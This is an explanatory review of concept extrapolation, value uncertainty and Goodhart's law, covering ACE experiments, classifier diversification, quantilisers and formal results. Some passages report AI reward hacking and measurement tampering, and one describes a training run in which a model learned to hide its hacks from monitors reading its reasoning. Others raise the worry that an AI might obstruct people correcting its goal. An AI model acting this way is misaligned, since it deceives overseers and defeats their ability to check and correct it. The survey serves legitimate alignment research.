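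The team trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on levels with the coin at the right. Their own agent used ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). After similar initial training, it explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at an image for each candidate and picked the correct one. The team then tested the agents on levels with randomly placed coins.

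| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person picked a candidate | 71.70% |

The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, based on how much each agent outperformed random moves (16.20 and 3.63 percentage points). The agent that achieved it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from a wrong goal and how many from lava and monsters.

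The CoinRun experiment tests every part of the procedure except detecting the split, which the researchers already knew about. It is also the only one of these experiments in which an agent optimises a reward it has extrapolated. But the optimisation was mild. The version with human feedback trained on its chosen reward for 100,000 steps, in a game with few ways to exploit a mistake.

### Teaching classifiers to disagree

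ACE was proprietary in 2023, but Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) explained how it works and tested it on six datasets in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. ACE trains two classifiers that must both get the labelled examples right. The engineers also give it a minimum for how often the two underlying features disagree in the unlabelled data. If the minimum is 10%, ACE looks for the tenth of the unlabelled examples where disagreement seems most likely and trains the classifiers to disagree confidently on those, without pushing them to disagree on the rest.

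Earlier methods made stronger assumptions than ACE about how the features are related. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al., 2023) introduced DivDis, which also generates several hypotheses and then selects one using extra information, such as a few new labels. DivDis trains its classifiers to be statistically independent on the unlabelled data. Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct pair of classifiers achieves the best possible score under this rule only if the real features are also independent, which for two evenly balanced features means disagreeing on exactly half of the examples. Another method, D-BAT, rewards disagreement on every example, which is right only if the features always disagree. ACE's rule works at any rate of disagreement above the engineers' minimum.

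The choice of minimum still matters a lot. In Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds against land or water, ACE with a minimum of 50% identified the bird correctly 92.8% of the time and the background 90.7%. With a minimum of 10%, its scores fell to 88.9% and 74.0%. DivDis scored 91.0% and 72.9%. This version of Waterbirds includes some labelled pictures in which the bird and background don't match, so it is easier than a case where the labels fit both equally well.

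The team also tried ACE on a problem closer to AI safety, where an AI may tamper with the measurements that people use to check its work. One classifier should learn whether the measurements look good, and the other whether the outcome is good. The researchers specified that the two could disagree only when the measurements looked good but the outcome was bad. This also identified which classifier was which, so nobody had to choose between them afterwards. On one benchmark, ACE came within 1% of the best existing method at telling real successes from fake ones. On another, it beat several simpler methods but not the best one. ACE achieved these results without access to the measurements that might have been tampered with.

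Daniels and colleagues warned that classifiers can learn to disagree about irrelevant features while getting the labelled examples right. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2024), an earlier study of similar methods, found that the best learning algorithm depends on the unlabelled data, and that picking the second-best can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Generating more hypotheses didn't solve this. *DIVERSE* (2026) generates candidates with less computation by modifying a trained network to get variants that are about as accurate but make different predictions, though it doesn't address which variant people want.

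All of these image and tampering tests measure classifiers on fixed sets of examples. A powerful AI that used a classifier as its goal would search for situations that the classifier wrongly rates as good, and none of the tests includes an agent that does this.

Language models face the same kind of ambiguity. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) showed nine models the choices of a user who always preferred, say, avoiding harm in formal language to promoting justice in informal language. It then swapped the two styles. On average, the models followed the value rather than the style only 30% of the time. The user's choices fit both readings, so following the style isn't a logical error, but the models usually picked the reading that most people would consider less important. Telling them to follow the deeper value helped, though they still did so less than half the time.

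### Readings that are exact opposites

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a problem with combining readings. Suppose an AI has learned that he wants his bank balance to be high. He might always want this, or he might want it only until the Bitcoin blockchain, which keeps getting longer, reaches a certain length, and then want a low balance. All the evidence so far fits both readings. After that point, a balance of b is worth b on one reading and −b on the other, so the average is zero whatever the balance. Using logarithms doesn't help, because log b and −log b also cancel.

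Armstrong replied that conservative combination was "more a placeholder than a full method". He agreed that it doesn't really work for directly opposed values. An AI can easily combine desires for paperclips and human flourishing, because the universe has room for both, but it can't do this with desires for happiness and suffering. He would ignore the second reading of Filan's wishes unless there was some evidence for it, such as Filan having said he planned to cash out at that point.

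He also argued that strange readings would tend to cancel out. For each reading in which Filan suddenly stops caring about his balance, there is another in which he suddenly cares twice as much. If the original value is b, these readings give 0 and 2b, which average to b. But a complete reversal, −b, would need a reading of 3b to bring the average back to b, because −b and 2b average to only b/2.

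Filan asked why the AI wouldn't average the original value with its opposite and get zero. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction, the question of why we should expect the future to resemble the past. The AI needs some prior reason to consider a reversal unlikely. Simplicity is one, but he didn't want to rely on it too heavily. He put more weight on the facts that people's other values don't reverse for no reason and that most people would say they don't want this one to either.

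This seems a reasonable way to deal with the blockchain, but it requires the AI to discard the bad reading before it combines the rest. Filan contrasted the blockchain with a change that switched off everyone's consciousness. Both would be new to the AI, but only the loss of consciousness should affect what it values. Armstrong said people find this obvious because they use their judgement about what is relevant. He expected an AI to get some of that judgement from what people say about their preferences, and some from rules programmers add by hand, such as "don't assume that values randomly reverse". When Filan asked how to write such a rule in code, Armstrong suggested scoring each reading on several criteria, including simplicity, and choosing the one with the best total. He didn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other.

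## Which Goodhart failures the approach covers and which it does not

In April 2019, Armstrong claimed that handling uncertainty well would leave no Goodhart problem. Demski replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that he might agree, but only about regressional Goodhart, and only if handling uncertainty well included learning from past errors. Armstrong's examples are mostly of extremal Goodhart. Uncertainty about values helps less with causal failures, which come from mistakes about how the world works, and adversarial failures, which come from opponents.

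### Regressional: discounting the noise

Suppose the true values of some options follow a bell curve around 0, and an AI sees only noisy scores. If the noise has the same variance as the true values, the AI should expect an option with a score of 10 to be worth about 5. If another option scores 8 but its noise has a ninth of that variance, the AI should expect it to be worth 7.2 and choose it instead. An AI that averages over the possible true values makes this correction automatically.

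The correction is only as good as the AI's beliefs about the noise. Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart. If none of its hypotheses describes the error, a Bayesian AI can repeatedly see its estimates come out too high without fully correcting them. He therefore wanted the AI to be calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve its estimates by systematically moving them up or down according to their size. If options that a calibrated AI rates at 7 keep turning out to be worth 5, it will stop rating them at 7. Demski saw a hint of this in Armstrong's robot, which learns that people keep underestimating how many objects they value.

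Calibration prevents the AI from expecting too much of the option it chooses, but the AI can still miss a better one, a loss Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable. A calibrated AI may know that its choice is probably worth 7.2, but another option could be worth 9, and the AI can't tell which from the scores. Calibration also depends on experience, so it guarantees little about extreme values the AI has rarely encountered.

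### Extremal: noticing that conditions have changed

Armstrong's approach is best suited to cases like the x and y example, where several formulas fit familiar conditions. The AI keeps all of them in a mixture, and when they give different results in unfamiliar conditions, it has a reason to be careful or to ask.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a "change in regime", in which the relationship between proxy and goal changes beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may under-report speeds above those it was built for. Someone could learn exactly how its readings relate to damage in ordinary weather and still be wrong about a hurricane. An AI that relied on this gauge alone might not notice the change, because the data from ordinary weather doesn't show it. The AI would need a candidate that already allowed for the change, or other evidence that conditions were new.

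Armstrong had two ideas about what an AI should do once it notices an ambiguity. It could resolve the ambiguity by extending its concepts, or it could avoid distant, ambiguous situations by default. David Manheim pointed out in 2019 that the two are somewhat at odds. Avoiding ambiguous situations gives an AI little practice at working out what people would want in them, and an AI that is good at working this out has less reason to avoid them. Manheim thought designers could partly reconcile the two strategies by pursuing neither fully. They could limit how far the AI strays from its original strategy and how much it infers without an outside check, though someone would have to choose those limits.

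Designers of quantilisers face a similar choice. A quantiliser limits how hard it optimises by picking at random from, say, the top 1% of the actions a person might take, ranked by the proxy. It never picks an action more than 100 times as often as the person would, so it causes at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as copying the person. This bound covers even harms that nobody has thought of, as long as people rarely cause them. But the method doesn't show whether 1% is the right level. Armstrong objected that people have to guess both how much harm the AI could do by pushing the proxy and how modest a target would prevent it.

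His alternative was to limit the AI by the features of its outcomes, as with the surgical AI that raises its score while keeping what usually goes with a successful operation. He thought this was easier to calibrate, because people can look at the features and say which ones may change. It also lets the AI use the laser, which an AI that sampled from surgeons' usual actions would never choose. However, it protects only the features the AI has found in its records, while the quantiliser's guarantee doesn't need a list of features.

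Demski liked that a quantiliser can safely optimise harder as it becomes more certain of the utility function. He suspected that representing uncertainty, however accurately, justifies only a limited amount of optimisation.

### Causal: mixing measures that track real causes

Commenting on Demski's post, Manheim argued that a mixture of measures can reduce causal Goodhart if some of them track real causes of the goal. In his example, designers mistake endorphins, chemicals the brain releases during pleasure, for all of human happiness. An AI told to maximize endorphins might fill the universe with drugged rats. If the designers instead split the weight equally between endorphins and a fuller account of life satisfaction, people with satisfying lives score on both measures, because they produce endorphins too.

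If we scale each measure so that the best use of a unit of resources scores 1, the rats score 1 for endorphins and 0 for satisfaction, an average of 0.5. If satisfied people score 1 for satisfaction and 0.5 for endorphins, they average 0.75, and the AI prefers them. But if endorphins have a weight of 0.9, the rats score 0.9 and the people 0.55, so the AI prefers the rats. Manheim accepted that no mixture can fix a bad enough objective.

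Demski answered with the example of an AI that gives equal probability to wanting paperclips and wanting staples. An object that works as both might have to be much larger than either, in which case the AI does better by making only paperclips or only staples. Manheim thought causal cases were more favourable, because acting on a real cause of the goal tends to raise every measure that goes with it, while raising one of those measures does not affect the cause. He suggested exploring the idea on causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what), though he wasn't sure how.

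Some causal failures have little to do with values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who builds many windmills in a windy area, which slows the wind. A mixture of objectives won't help if the planner hasn't considered this effect.

Google ran into a failure of this general kind while training a language model. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to get a good grade. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run in which training put pressure directly on the model's reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks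 about as often as before.

The run wasn't part of any production model, and it didn't involve concept extrapolation. It resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which an intervention changes the measure but doesn't affect the goal. Google detected the failure because it also looked for signs of hacking in the solutions, which supports Manheim's case for using several measures. The episode also shows a limit to Armstrong's point that V is an AI's goal and not a check on it, because developers still rely on checks, and adding uncertainty to the goal doesn't make a check more reliable.

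### Adversarial: when the worst case is the likely one

Armstrong conceded that his 2018 model doesn't handle adversarial Goodhart. In that model, which variables matter doesn't depend on the AI's plans, whereas an opponent can respond to those plans. A reader of *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* illustrated the difference with landmines. A vehicle has to get from A to B, and every route crosses places that might be mined. The driver knows how many mines the enemy has and how often they fail, but can't predict where they are.

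Suppose there are two roads and one mine, which goes off half the time. If the driver thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either road, each road carries a 25% risk, so the driver may as well take the shorter one. But an enemy who expects this will mine the shorter road, so the real risk is 50%. If the driver tosses a coin to choose the road, the risk is 25% wherever the mine is. A driver who judges each plan by its worst case will toss the coin.

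The reader noted that this looks a lot like the hard minimum, which Armstrong had argued against because it gives remote possibilities as much weight as likely ones. That objection is good when chance determines which variables matter, but an enemy searches for the worst possibility and makes it happen. A Bayesian driver could also arrive at the coin toss by modelling the enemy's reasoning, and Demski accepted that game theory more or less fits within Bayesianism. He objected that representing uncertainty about values doesn't supply this reasoning. He thought overcoming adversarial Goodhart seemed to require randomisation, as in a quantiliser.

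An opponent can exploit ordinary noise too. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, an agent first selects states by its own goal multiplied by a noise term, X. A regulator then selects from the remaining states by its own goal plus X. If X averages zero, the agent's measure is unrelated to its goal across all possible states. But the regulator favours states where X is high, and among those states the agent's measure and goal rise together, so the regulator's selection helps the agent achieve its goal. Even a regulator that had learned the right discount for noise would still be vulnerable, because the agent changes which states are left to choose from.

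### Ambiguity that no further fact resolves

Calibration assumes there is a true value for an estimate to match. Armstrong thought this assumption was often wrong for human values. In a 2019 example, he imagined a person who has never thought about population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. An AI runs 100 reasonable simulations that introduce the person to the subject in slightly different ways. The person favors total well-being in 45 of them, average well-being in 15, and a compromise in 40.

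The AI then knows everything about the person's potential opinions, but not which to act on. Armstrong called this "fuzziness" to distinguish it from uncertainty, which more information could reduce. The designers have to decide what to do about it. They could round the result to total well-being, or put the three views on a common scale and weight them 45, 15 and 40. If they were more worried about losing something important, they could use equal weights or a softened minimum.

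Fuzziness was partly a response to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. Dai had pointed to earlier work on AIs that defer to people because they are uncertain about human values. Such an AI has no further reason to defer once it has resolved its uncertainty. Fuzziness never goes away, so the caution it produces remains however much the AI learns.

But Dai also objected that an AI optimising a permanently blurred goal might spend an astronomical amount of resources on values that people could have had but don't. People could avoid this by shutting the AI down in time, but most of the safety would then come from their ability to do so. The AI might also obstruct people who tried to clarify their own values, because their clarified values would differ from its goal and they would want to change that goal.

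Armstrong replied that people could accept a known loss to avoid a likely disaster, especially if human values have diminishing returns. If value grows with the square root of resources, for instance, an AI that spends 45% of its resources on what people really want achieves 67% of the possible value, compared with 45% if returns are linear. His own example doesn't fit this assumption well, because someone who cares about total well-being thinks twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. Diminishing returns also don't answer Dai's worry about obstruction. Armstrong had said that he wasn't trying to design an AI that accepts correction, and that he was researching other ways to work out people's actual values.

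### What the formal results assume

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete proxy is certain to do damage. They assume that people want more of every attribute, that resources are limited, and that the proxy omits at least one attribute. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An attribute with a value of 5 therefore uses 25 of that budget of 100, which is the square-root rule again.

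Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. The designers use revenue plus engagement as their proxy.

| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 16 |
| Best possible | 5 each | 5 each | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 |
| Mixture at its maximum | 6.3 each | 3.2 each | 19.0 |

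The AI with the mixture is sure that revenue and engagement matter, and it gives diversity and well-being a 50% chance each. The theorem doesn't apply to this AI because its objective covers all four attributes. But if well-being is missing from the AI's model, the theorem applies however carefully the AI weighs the other three.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns help to guarantee damage when the proxy omits attributes that people value. As the AI increases the attributes in the proxy, each further unit adds less value, while the omitted attributes become scarcer and more valuable. In Armstrong's model, the same property makes the AI spread its budget widely. Diminishing returns therefore protect the attributes on the AI's list but make it more harmful to leave one off.

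The theorem also needs some omitted attribute to be able to fall far enough. Neth gives an example in which the true utility is x + y and both start at 2. An AI that maximises x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, so utility rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. He also objects that the theorem's main condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. His own condition is that losing some omitted attribute entirely would be worse than the present. This depends only on how people rank outcomes, so the speed at which returns diminish matters only if it changes that ranking.

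Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies close to Armstrong's. An AI could keep the attributes that the proxy omits at their current levels, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, or people could keep updating the proxy as different attributes become important. Neth objects that people use a proxy because some features are hard to measure, and that they would still have to measure those features. He adds that even a whole set of proxies can miss something. Armstrong's view that an AI's goal need not be measurable partly answers Neth, but the AI's model must still include the relevant features.

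*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* provides a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy reward in environments with finitely many states and actions. In the paper's experiments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule requires an upper limit on the "angle" between the proxy and the true reward, which measures how differently they rank ways of behaving. The AI stops before any reward within that angle starts to fall. This prevented every such fall in the experiments, but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designers underestimate the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the AI will stop before the true reward falls.

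This rule already includes uncertainty about values, in a worst-case form. It stops the AI as soon as going further would lower one possible reward, even if most would still rise, which is the kind of sacrifice Armstrong disliked in the hard minimum. The result also applies to a Bayesian mixture, because an average of rewards is itself a reward at some angle to the true one. A good mixture makes the angle smaller, so the AI can safely go further. The result covers only rewards that don't shrink as the agent collects them, so it excludes the diminishing returns that kept Armstrong's robot moving between two squares.

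*Take Goodhart Seriously* bases its case for limiting optimisation on how often extreme values occur. Selecting for a high proxy still does some good if very large gaps between proxy and goal are rarer than very large values of the goal, but further optimisation can become useless or harmful if the gaps are more common. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of probability distributions. A mixture might make large gaps rarer, but the designers couldn't confirm this without a formal description of the goal. Diminishing returns in the goal alone could make things worse, since they make very large values of the goal rarer. They help more if every candidate has them too, because the gaps then can't grow as fast.

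*Take Goodhart Seriously* also argues that a trained system won't exactly satisfy even a perfect objective, because its data, computing power and size are all finite. Armstrong's approach could improve the objective, but it wouldn't make the system satisfy that objective exactly.
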